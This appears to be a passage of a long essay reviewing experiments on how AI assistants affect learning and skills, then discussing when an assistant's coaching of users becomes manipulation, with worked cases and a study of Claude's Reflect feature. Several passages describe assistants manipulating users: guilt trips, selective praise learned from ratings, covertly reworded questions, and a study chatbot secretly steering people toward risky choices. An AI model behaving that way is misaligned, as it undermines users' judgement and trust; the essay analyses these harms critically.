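Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised, then sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The classes differed only in what they had during practice. Some had their books and notes. Some had GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chatbot. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers.

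Pupils with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than those with books, but 17% worse on the exam an hour later. Pupils with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same on the exam. GPT Tutor, which people often cite as the version that fixed the problem, removed the harm, but its gains in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

The first version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* tested two explanations for the loss. GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, so pupils might have learned wrong methods from it. But its logical errors, by far the most common kind, had no detectable effect on how much pupils lost on the matching exam problems. It is more likely that pupils relied on the chatbot to solve the problems for them, since their most common message was "What is the answer?" Pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with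 GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

Something similar happens to adults doing sums they learned at school. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave Americans recruited online a series of fraction problems. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already primed with each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. They also skipped more, 20% against 11%.

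That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had kept only people who solved at least three of the early problems, and someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying answers. In a second experiment with 585 people, they screened everyone beforehand with an unaided test. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it at the same point as the AI. The gap in solving shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still significant, and the gap in skipping (10% against 7%) could easily be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, fitted the same pattern.

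Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The people who used AI had missed a chance to warm up, and may have had less patience for doing by hand what the AI had just been doing for them. Their pay also didn't depend on their answers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI help can displace practice and effort, but weak evidence that it erodes skills people already have.

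In an experiment run through a fellowship at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) gave 52 working programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. All of them wrote Python at least weekly and could search the web during the tasks, and a random half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, the median programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to work out what caused them, while the median programmer with AI had run into one.

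From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the people with AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
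| Started with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the ranking could change in a larger study. Still, the two people at the top had let the assistant write the code. People who copied the code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

### When the AI explains

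Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall result with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI and had a ChatGPT account open. The others had only the web, the library and a short introductory reading. All then took a test without help, and about a week later they came back for another test and essay, also without help. Nobody had told them to expect these.

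Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. After a week, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50%, and also wrote somewhat better essays without AI. Neither of these later differences quite reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068 and 0.083).

The first result is probably too high, because more of the students with AI broke the rules during the first test. Leaving out everyone who admitted to this cuts the effect from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. No one broke the rules in the second session, so the later result doesn't have this problem.

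How students used the AI also mattered. Most AI users treated it as a tutor, mainly asking it to explain things, and a week later they were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead of the control group on the test. About six people, 9% of the AI users, had it write for them. Their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than the control group's, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better and perhaps slightly worse. The fall in their marks is unlikely to be due to chance, but we can't tell from six volunteers at one selective college how often this happens elsewhere.

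An AI can also teach roughly as well as a person over an hour. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people practice versions of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, before and after an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, an expert human tutor on a video call, or educational videos about something else. Compared with the videos, AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points. AI tutoring did 0.6 points worse than human tutoring, with a plausible range from 2.2 points worse to 1 point better. The data were not precise enough to establish that the two were equivalent on the verbal questions alone.

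Everyone took the second test unaided, but straight after the lesson. The control group did no GRE work in that hour except review earlier mistakes, as everyone did. The trial therefore shows that an hour with an AI tutor beats an hour of unrelated videos. It didn't test whether the tutor beats an hour alone with a practice book, the comparison in which GPT Base did badly.

Writing may be one area where people can learn from an AI without much effort. In one experiment on cover letters, people who practised with an AI tool worked less hard than those who practised without it, but their writing improved more. People who only looked at an AI-written letter, without practising, improved as much as those who practised with the tool. The tenant might therefore learn something about repair letters just from reading the good ones the AI writes for her.

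### In ordinary classrooms

Two large trials reported in 2026 followed pupils for longer. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Guided Learning, the teaching mode of Google's assistant, in half of their maths lessons. Teachers set the aims and wrote the opening prompts, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class discussed the work afterwards. The other classes carried on as usual, though their teachers had received the same training.

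Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Plausible effects range widely, from 0.03 to 0.49. An outside company wrote and ran the final test, which pupils presumably took without Gemini. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils at the end and 1,423 with complete data. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more than the rest.

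The other trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The pupils were behind in maths and attended daily remedial sessions. Randomly chosen year groups spent these sessions using Khan Academy, a site with lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The other year groups had their usual mix of teaching and maths software, without an AI tutor. Scores on the district's regular benchmark test, which pupils again presumably took unaided, rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year.

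Oreopoulos and Low doubt that Khanmigo contributed much to the gains, because practice on Khan Academy without the tutor seems to produce similar ones. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one or two words, or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen pupil, but "most students don't use it that way."

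### Why the results differ

Converting the main results to standard deviations makes them easier to compare:

| Trial | What the comparison group did | When the test came | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Practised with books | Same session | −0.2 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Practised with books | Same session | 0.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solved the same problems alone | Minutes later | −0.2 |
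| Shen and Tamkin | Did the same tasks with web search | Straight after | −0.7 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Studied the same topic without AI | Straight after, then a week later | +0.3, then +0.2 |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Watched unrelated videos | Straight after | +0.4 |
| Google | Had ordinary lessons | After eight weeks of use | +0.3 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Had ordinary remedial sessions | Each term for two years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |

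The scales aren't identical, and the −0.7 comes from the smallest trial. With 26 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is nearly 0.8 or larger, so small trials that do detect an effect tend to overestimate its size.

In the three rows with a loss, the comparison group spent the time practising roughly what the test asked for, so help that replaced this practice was bound to make people do worse on the test. The Middlebury students were learning a subject from scratch, where a good explanation helps more, and those with AI kept working, spending less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching.

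Who does the thinking probably explains most of the rest. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group told Liu and colleagues that they mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the control group, which never had AI. But people in the AI group who never used it solved 89%. The AI can't have taught them anything, so at least part of the difference between these groups must come from the kind of people in them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. In its experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone, but they may have asked because they were struggling.

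Trials that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same tool avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six of them. In four, steering people away from ready-made answers raised their later unaided scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The methods included a tutoring prompt, written guidance and a requirement to take notes. In one of the other two, students learned no more from a scaffolded tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam marks. So the way people use an assistant does seem to affect how well they later do without it, and changing it helps more often than not.

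The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is one of the four, and it changed two things at once. GPT Tutor withheld answers and also had the correct ones, while GPT Base gave wrong answers about half the time. None of the trials here tested fading, the gradual withdrawal of help.

A tutor that withholds answers also can't help people who don't use it. Pupils in Tennessee didn't have to use Khanmigo, and they mostly ignored it. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes used it for at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for, and only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get direct answers. Using an AI more doesn't always have the same effect. More time with a tutor that asks questions seems to help, but in the logic-puzzle experiment, making AI help cheaper led people to ask for it more often, and the help seemed to displace their own reasoning.

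The teacher may have made the difference in Sierra Leone. Google concedes that it tested the whole arrangement, including lesson plans, work in pairs and class discussion, and that the teachers were as essential as the software. To separate the effect of the teaching from that of the software, the study would have had to give the comparison classes the same kind of lesson with a textbook or worksheet instead of Gemini. The Tennessee pupils also had a teacher in the room, but each decided when to talk to the tutor. Someone using an ordinary assistant at home has no teacher and no upcoming test, and can get an answer with one message, so their situation is closest to that of the pupils with GPT Base.

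### If the assistant is always there

Many people would say it doesn't matter whether they keep their skills, because they have an assistant on their phone, they will have a better one next year, and a test without it measures something they never have to do. Similarly, few people can still find a square root by hand, and hardly anyone misses being able to.

The Turkish results support this argument more than the paper's title suggests. With GPT Base, pupils scored 0.137 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the problems they did with it and 0.054 lower on those they did without it. If all problems count equally, a pupil's average score is higher overall if she has the chatbot for more than 0.054/(0.137 + 0.054), or about 28%, of them. GPT Base got half its answers wrong. A current model would solve nearly all of the practice problems, so the break-even share would be lower unless the loss grew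 too. Someone who doesn't spend time learning to write repair letters can also use that time for something she cares about more.

The strongest reply is that an assistant can be available all the time and still be wrong, and then someone has to notice. Anthropic makes this case about programming, arguing that people will still need enough skill to catch errors, guide the work and oversee AI where the stakes are high. Finding errors was also where the programmers who learned Trio with an assistant fell furthest behind.

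For example, suppose an assistant makes a serious legal mistake in 2% of letters, and the manager of the forty flats sends 1,000 of them. If she knows tenancy law well, she catches 80% of the 20 bad letters and sends 4. If she has forgotten it, she catches 30% and sends 14. With a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes, those numbers fall to 0.4 and 1.4. So lost skill does less harm as models improve, and a second model that checks the first would reduce the harm further. But a person who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. Aviation has long faced this problem. Autopilot is nearly always available, but Bastani and colleagues note that American regulators still advised pilots to use it less, so that they can fly when it fails.

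Subject skill may also make people better at using the assistant. According to Contractor and Reyes, an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In Sierra Leone, the stronger pupils gained more, and Khan Academy's leaders have said that pupils often struggle to phrase the questions a tutor needs. Somebody who has never learned what a good repair letter looks like will find it hard to ask for one, or to see that the draft isn't one. If so, a coach that teaches only prompting relies on subject skill that its users may be losing.

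Dependence does little harm where mistakes are minor or easy to notice, or where some other reliable check exists, so whether the AI is always available seems the wrong question. Someone who needs a script to rename 400 photos can run it on a copy of the folder and see whether it works. A tenant who writes to her landlord once a year loses little by never learning to do it alone, provided somebody who knows the law can look at the rare letter that matters. One person can safely leave a skill to others, but if all the juniors in a profession do so, it will eventually run out of people who can check the work, and no individual junior has much reason to prevent that.

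### Trials nobody has run yet

In the trials that took the AI away and tested people again later, the last test came at most a week afterward. The school trials lasted longer, but they tested pupils during or just after the period of AI use, so they can't show whether the gains last or whether a loss would have disappeared with a little practice.

The longest record of skills comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users improved more slowly if their practice records showed stronger signs of AI use. Among users on the rosters of two elite contests, signs of AI use weren't linked to slower improvement. One possible explanation is that these contests forbid AI, so they select people who use it to practise more rather than less. But the study didn't assign users to practise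 with or without AI, and the site doesn't record who had AI help.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the gap in the evidence is hard to close. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only for small numbers of people over short periods. AI companies have records of enormous numbers of people using assistants at work, but the records don't show what those people can do without the assistant.

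For adults at work, the evidence is limited and mixed. Besides the patent lawyers and the programmers, Contractor and Reyes mention customer-support agents who seem to have learned from an AI's suggestions, and adults with little schooling who kept some of their improvement on a later task without AI. Shen and Tamkin would like a study that follows novices at a real company for months, and they note that they didn't measure prompting skill. That omission matters most for coaching, because no trial has yet tracked both rows of the repair-letter table in the same people.

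A trial could test this by following new staff for a year in jobs such as managing property or handling insurance claims. One group would use an assistant that simply does what they ask. A second would use the same assistant with coaching in prompting added, and a third would use it with coaching in the work itself. For example, the third group's assistant might ask them to decide what a letter should demand before it drafts the letter. Every three months, each person would do one task alone, do another with a standard assistant that offers no coaching, and check a draft with planted mistakes. The trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups.

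Measuring dependence in the strict sense would also require a group with no assistant, which may no longer be possible. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, even though the sessions lasted only about an hour. A more realistic test would have randomly chosen staff work without AI one day a week. If after a year they did better than their colleagues without the assistant and no worse with it, a little regular practice would be enough to prevent much of the harm.

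If people coached in prompting improved with the assistant but fell behind the others when working alone, the fear about coaching would be justified, and companies that offer it should warn their users. If they kept up with the others both with and without the assistant, dependence would be a reason to change how assistants give answers but not an objection to coaching. The group coached in the work itself might do best in both conditions but take longer to get there. Employers would then have to decide how much of a new employee's training time to pay for.

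## Where coaching ends and manipulation begins

Coaching that leaves people's skills intact can still be objectionable if it bypasses their judgement. Suppose a developer wants the tenant to put dates in her requests. The assistant could tell her that repair letters need them. It could also reply curtly whenever she leaves them out, or complain that she has made the job harder. Any of these might give her the habit, but only explaining the need for dates is clearly coaching.

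### What makes influence manipulative

Many people would say that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. If that means influencing people without their noticing or thinking about it, as in the usual example of subliminal advertising, hardly anything an assistant does would count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) points out that such a strict definition would also miss guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which leave people able to think.

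A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad. Someone who dresses up for a job interview influences the panel without giving them much reason to hire him, and few people would call that manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of testimony, since people mostly accept what a credible speaker tells them without weighing it. The tenant does this when she takes the assistant's word that repair letters need dates, but her trust doesn't make the tip manipulative.

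Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them, and the person doesn't know this and couldn't easily find out. They stress secrecy because people can take an influence into account once they know about it. They don't regard nutrition labels as manipulative, because labels are open and help people think. But they find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting healthier food at eye level.

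Some manipulation is open, though. Klenk mentions an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can work even on buyers who know what she is doing. He also mentions the "roach motel", a subscription so tiresome to cancel that people give up. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. That might explain the cookies but not the subscription, which wears customers down whether or not they recognize the tactic.

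Their definition also requires intent. Klenk describes website owners who let software test several designs and automatically keep the one that sells most. The owners may end up with a manipulative page that nobody planned. An assistant trained on ratings can pick up manipulative habits in much the same way, so such a definition could miss the cases that worry people most.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped introduce the idea of nudges, argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an attempt to influence someone is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this standard, reminding someone that a bill is due isn't manipulative, and neither is warning a driver about a crash. Sunstein adds that people often feel betrayed, with good reason, when they find out they have been manipulated.

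Sunstein himself concedes one difficulty, which is that some judgements are properly automatic, such as whether a food is appealing. If a friend uses a disgusting picture to put someone off a dish she enjoys, that may well be manipulation, even though her liking for the dish didn't require reflection. Influence can also manipulate a person while engaging his reflection. An assistant might give the charity treasurer three sound reasons for preferring short reports but leave out that they make overspending harder to see. He would weigh the reasons carefully, but the assistant's selection would have made his conclusion almost inevitable.

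In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein defines manipulation more narrowly, as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. To illustrate it, he jokes to his interviewer that he spent 15 years on his book, has two children and two dogs, and doesn't know how he will cope if people dislike it. The example doesn't fit his definition well, because nobody listening was tricked. It works by pressure, which many philosophers treat as a separate kind of manipulation.

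Klenk prefers to ask why the manipulator chose a particular means of influence. On his account, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and its method wasn't chosen to show the person reasons. This covers systems without intentions, because one can ask what function their behaviour serves. If training made an assistant warm because warmth raised ratings, the warmth is suspect whether or not anyone planned it. But a friendly "good morning" would then be suspect too, although it is harmless. Klenk acknowledges the risk that his account makes all generative AI manipulative by definition.

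Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation does to people. Susser and colleagues think its deepest harm is to autonomy. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. If they are right, users may have been manipulated even if they still feel in charge of their lives.

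### When a change in values is legitimate

Most of these accounts concern single decisions. Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023) is about changes in what people value, which matter more when somebody uses the same assistant for years. Ammann argues that human values are malleable and that some changes in them are legitimate. On this view, whether a change is legitimate depends mainly on how it came about, particularly whether the person could take an active part in directing it.

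Someone who sets out to learn to love classical music can't yet see everything good about it. But she chooses to listen, notices her taste changing and can stop. If a streaming service had quietly narrowed her playlists instead, she might have ended up with the same taste without any say in it.

However, a change in someone's values doesn't seem to require their participation to be legitimate. Grief and parenthood change people's values without anyone directing the process, and few would call the results illegitimate. Participation also isn't always enough. A man who joins a high-pressure sect may work hard at changing himself, and the sect relies on his effort. Similarly, a user eager to become "good at AI" might willingly learn to want whatever the product does well. So it also matters whether she knows who is directing the lessons and what they stand to gain.

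### Teaching people to judge the way an algorithm assumes

In the closest experiment to this kind of coaching, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people compare short routes driven by a vehicle on a grid. The paper is titled *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In RLHF, an algorithm uses such comparisons to infer a reward function, which here means how many points each event is worth. This inference relies on an assumption about how people turn those points into a preference.

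The most common assumption is that people prefer the route with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the points earned along it. Another is that they prefer the route with less regret, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V is the highest total still obtainable from a given square.

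In the simplest version of the task, each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. Route A goes three squares straight towards the goal. Route B goes three squares directly away from it and picks up a coin on the third square.

| | Points along the route | Moves still needed | Best total after this start | Regret |
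|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −3 | 2 | −3 + 48 = 45 | 0 |
| Route B | −3 + 1 = −2 | 8 | −2 + 42 = 40 | 5 |

Route B scores better on partial return, and Route A scores better on regret. In both models, the probability that someone prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's advantage. With partial return, d is −1 and the probability is about 27%. With regret, d is 5 and the probability is over 99%.

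The choice of model matters because an algorithm can draw the wrong conclusion from people's choices. Suppose someone prefers route A because it is better driving. Under partial return, the two routes are equally long and differ only by a coin, so the algorithm infers from her choice that coins are bad. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that regret fits people's choices better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked whether they could instead get people to choose according to whichever model the algorithm used.

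The researchers tried three interventions, each with a control group. In the first, they displayed each route's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and let them practise with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (to encourage judging by partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (to encourage judging by regret).

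| Intervention | Target | People in the group | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the algorithm learn better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same task | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, it did worse |
| Training, same task | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
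| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 | No clear change | Yes |

The last column is based on the researchers' reading of graphs that show how often the learned reward function led to near-optimal driving, not on a statistical test. Showing the numbers is only a proof of concept, because calculating them requires the reward function that the algorithm is meant to learn.

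For the new task, people learned a rule on the delivery grid and then compared a spaceship's routes in a world with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and people had to learn a second world straight afterwards. The regret group did report more trouble focusing and following the rule. Regret training also had less room to change people's choices, because untrained people already chose largely according to regret. The researchers suggest teaching regret through quick intuition instead of calculation, which would probably suit users of an assistant better too.

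Users can follow their coaching without getting better results. On the original task, people trained in partial return did as they had been taught, yet the algorithm learned less from them than from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the partial return model. If two routes both have three moves, adding the same number of points to every move leaves the difference between the routes unchanged, so the algorithm can't tell from such pairs whether moving loses points or earns them. If the vehicle earns points by moving, it may have no incentive to reach its destination. The paper concludes that all the training improved what the algorithm learned, but this result is an exception.

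Rewording also had unexpected effects. In a version of the task with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third model, based on a route's expected outcome. Choices moved significantly towards the regret model instead, with no significant move towards the intended one. With only 10 people in each group, this may not hold up, but it suggests that developers can't assume users will take a reworded question as intended.

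### Did the training change only how people expressed their preferences?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they try to change only how a person uses her reward function to form a preference, not the reward function itself. If that distinction holds outside the laboratory, it would give coaching a clear boundary. An assistant could teach the treasurer to state what he wants in a form it can interpret, as long as it didn't change what he wants.

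But we can't learn from the experiment whether the boundary holds. Before participants compared any routes, the researchers taught them what each event was worth. Nobody had personal feelings about coins that the training might have changed. When someone who knows that a coin is worth 1 point learns to add up points, we can reasonably say that only her method has changed, because the point values don't depend on her.

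The tenant has no such list. Suppose the assistant shows her a firm letter and a mild one. She picks the firm one if it asks which would get the heating fixed sooner, and the mild one if it asks which shows better judgement about her lease. Either question might just bring out part of what she already wanted. But if she has never decided how much a quick repair matters compared with her landlord's goodwill, answering the same question every month could settle the matter for her.

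The paper itself gives a reason for doubt. It concludes from earlier research that people's judgements in RLHF are better understood as survey answers than as observations of stable underlying preferences. If people sometimes have no stable preference, then in those cases there is no clear difference between changing how they express a preference and changing the preference itself.

The claim probably applies best when the person has a definite aim that others can check. An aim such as "fixed by Friday" stays the same however the assistant asks about it, but preferences about tone, taste and priorities are less stable. Researchers could look for a lasting effect by asking trained and untrained users the same neutral question a month later, and by recording which drafts they send. If the groups still differed, the training would have changed more than their answers to one particular wording,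 though it might have changed their habits rather than their values.

### Five practical tests

No single account of manipulation covers every case, but together with the experiment they suggest five questions about any attempt to change a user:

- Is the influence disclosed, so that she knows what the assistant is trying to change and why?
- Does it still work once it is disclosed?
- Whose goal does it serve?
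- Can it be undone?
- Would she have accepted it beforehand, when she still had her earlier preferences?

The easiest question to test experimentally is whether influence still works once people are told about it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked each manipulative reply, and users could open them to see the tactic and the hidden aim behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people who saw no warnings.

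Much of that influence therefore depended on people not recognising it. But the word "manipulative" would probably make people wary of good advice too, and the study didn't include an honest adviser with the same warning. A fair test of coaching would describe it neutrally, for instance by saying "I'm suggesting this because requests with dates get better first drafts." If the tip then stopped working, that would count against the coaching.

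The test is also hard for an outsider to apply. Smith and colleagues took their labels from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies independently, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier work in which disclosing an adviser's bias backfired, because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

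### Five cases

Suppose an assistant tells a tenant that her repair letter needs the date the heating failed. This passes every test for coaching. The tip is more useful if the assistant explains it, and she can ignore it next time.

In another case, the assistant switches from asking "Which draft do you prefer?" to "Which draft reflects better judgement?" without explaining why, because the developer's algorithm learns more from answers to the second question. Users may benefit if the assistant understands them better, but the developer also benefits from a simpler algorithm, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list among the reasons for influencing people. A defender could say that the assistant has to ask something, and no wording is perfectly neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to arguments of this kind: passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into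 one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door.

The evening student declines a Python lesson, and the assistant replies, "I put a lot of thought into this lesson, so it's a shame you're giving up on yourself." He can clearly see what the assistant is doing, but he may take the lesson anyway to stop feeling bad.

The assistant treats the treasurer more respectfully. It argues openly for short reports, telling him what they leave out and that they cost the company less to produce, and he comes to prefer them.

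Finally, an assistant praises users only when their requests are easy. It writes "What a clear, sensible request" above the tenant's mild letters but never above her firm ones, and she gradually stops asking for firm letters.

| Case | Disclosed? | Works if disclosed? | Whose goal? | Can it be undone? | Acceptable beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing date | Yes | Yes | Hers | Yes, she can ignore it | Yes |
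| Reworded question | No | Probably | Both, but mainly the developer's | In future, but not for answers already used in training | Probably, if asked |
| Guilt about the lesson | Openly visible | Often | Perhaps his, perhaps the company's | Yes, he can stop the lesson | Probably not |
| Open case for short reports | Yes | Yes, if the reasons are good | Both | Only if he wants to | The method, yes; the result, perhaps not |
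| Praise for easy requests | No | Hardly | The system's score | Slowly, once she notices | No |

### Where the tests conflict

The guilt trip shows that openness isn't enough. The student knows what is happening and can abandon the lesson whenever he likes, but the influence still works. It is objectionable because he has to put up with feeling bad to refuse, so an honest offer must also be easy to turn down.

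Disclosure can also spoil a harmless test. Suppose the assistant stops reminding the manager of forty flats about dates, to find out whether she now remembers them. Announcing this each time would remind her. She could instead agree in advance that it will sometimes hold reminders back, so she knows about the practice but not when it is happening.

It makes more sense to ask whether a user could go back to her old way if she wanted to than whether the influence can be undone. The second test seems to count against all teaching, since nobody can easily unlearn that repair letters need dates, and a boost is meant to have lasting effects. The tenant can still leave the dates out tomorrow. The treasurer can always order a long report, but he no longer wants one, so a button that restores the old format keeps that option open without bringing back his earlier preference.

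A person's earlier preferences are an imperfect guide to whether it is acceptable to influence them in a particular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. She might well have approved in advance of a friend manipulating her into keeping to her decision, but it would still have been better for him to find another way. The treasurer might reject in advance a change he would have good reason to make. One way round this is to ask him about the method instead of the result. He can agree to see both kinds of report and hear an argument for the short one without agreeing to end up preferring it.

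Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that influence meant to improve someone's learning or health may still use manipulative means. But a self-interested tip can be honest. If a company taught users to include dates because complete requests are cheaper to process, the tip would still be true and useful. A company's self-interest is therefore a reason to examine its coaching more closely, but not enough to condemn it.

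When the tests disagree, the most useful question is whether the influence would still work if the assistant explained it plainly and the user could easily refuse. The missing date and the open case for short reports would still work. The guilt trip works only if refusing is uncomfortable, and the selective praise works only if the tenant doesn't notice the pattern. Some manipulation may be justified, for example to make a terrorist reveal where a bomb is. Coaching rarely has such a justification, because the assistant can nearly always tell the user what it thinks she should know.

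The selective praise is the hardest of the five to detect because it is visible only across many compliments. Klenk suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if it had aimed to show people reasons. A developer could ask independent readers to rate the clarity of a large sample of requests, then compare how often the assistant praised easy and hard requests that were equally clear. If it praised 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, clarity could not explain the difference. The developer should then find out whether training had rewarded that pattern and, if so, remove the reward.

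## Who gains and who carries the burden when users adapt

Coaching can benefit the company more than the user, even when it is honest and easy to refuse. People tend to stay with a product if it gives them better answers, but also if they have learned habits that work nowhere else. Users do the work of adapting, and some have to adapt much more than others.

### A coaching feature in use

Anthropic launched Reflect, a page in Claude's settings that summarises a person's own chats over the past month, or up to a year, on 9 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, the page opens with a short description of what the person worked on, then gives their most active day, their peak hour, the number of conversations and a breakdown by topic.

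The coaching appears in a section called "Expanding your skills", which sorts observations about the user under delegation, description, discernment and diligence, the four parts of Anthropic's fluency framework. An observation under delegation might be that the user hands over tasks only after settling the strategy herself. Each observation comes with a suggested next step. For example, a user who keeps explaining the same background may see a suggestion to start a Project, which groups related chats so that she doesn't have to repeat it.

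Other parts of the page are about using Claude less. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes occasional questions about what the user wants to keep doing herself even if Claude would be faster. She can also set quiet hours or a reminder to take a break after a certain time. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* explains that neither prevents her from continuing.

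Reflect works only if Claude's memory is on. It leaves out incognito chats and conversations that use a health integration. It doesn't draw on emails or files in connected services, though it may include what Claude wrote about them. Sensitive subjects can appear in general terms, but never at the top or with percentages. Anthropic promises not to use the insights for any other purpose. But a high-level summary can still reveal sensitive patterns, as Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* points out. The tenant might not want a flatmate to see that she spent a fifth of the month asking about debt.

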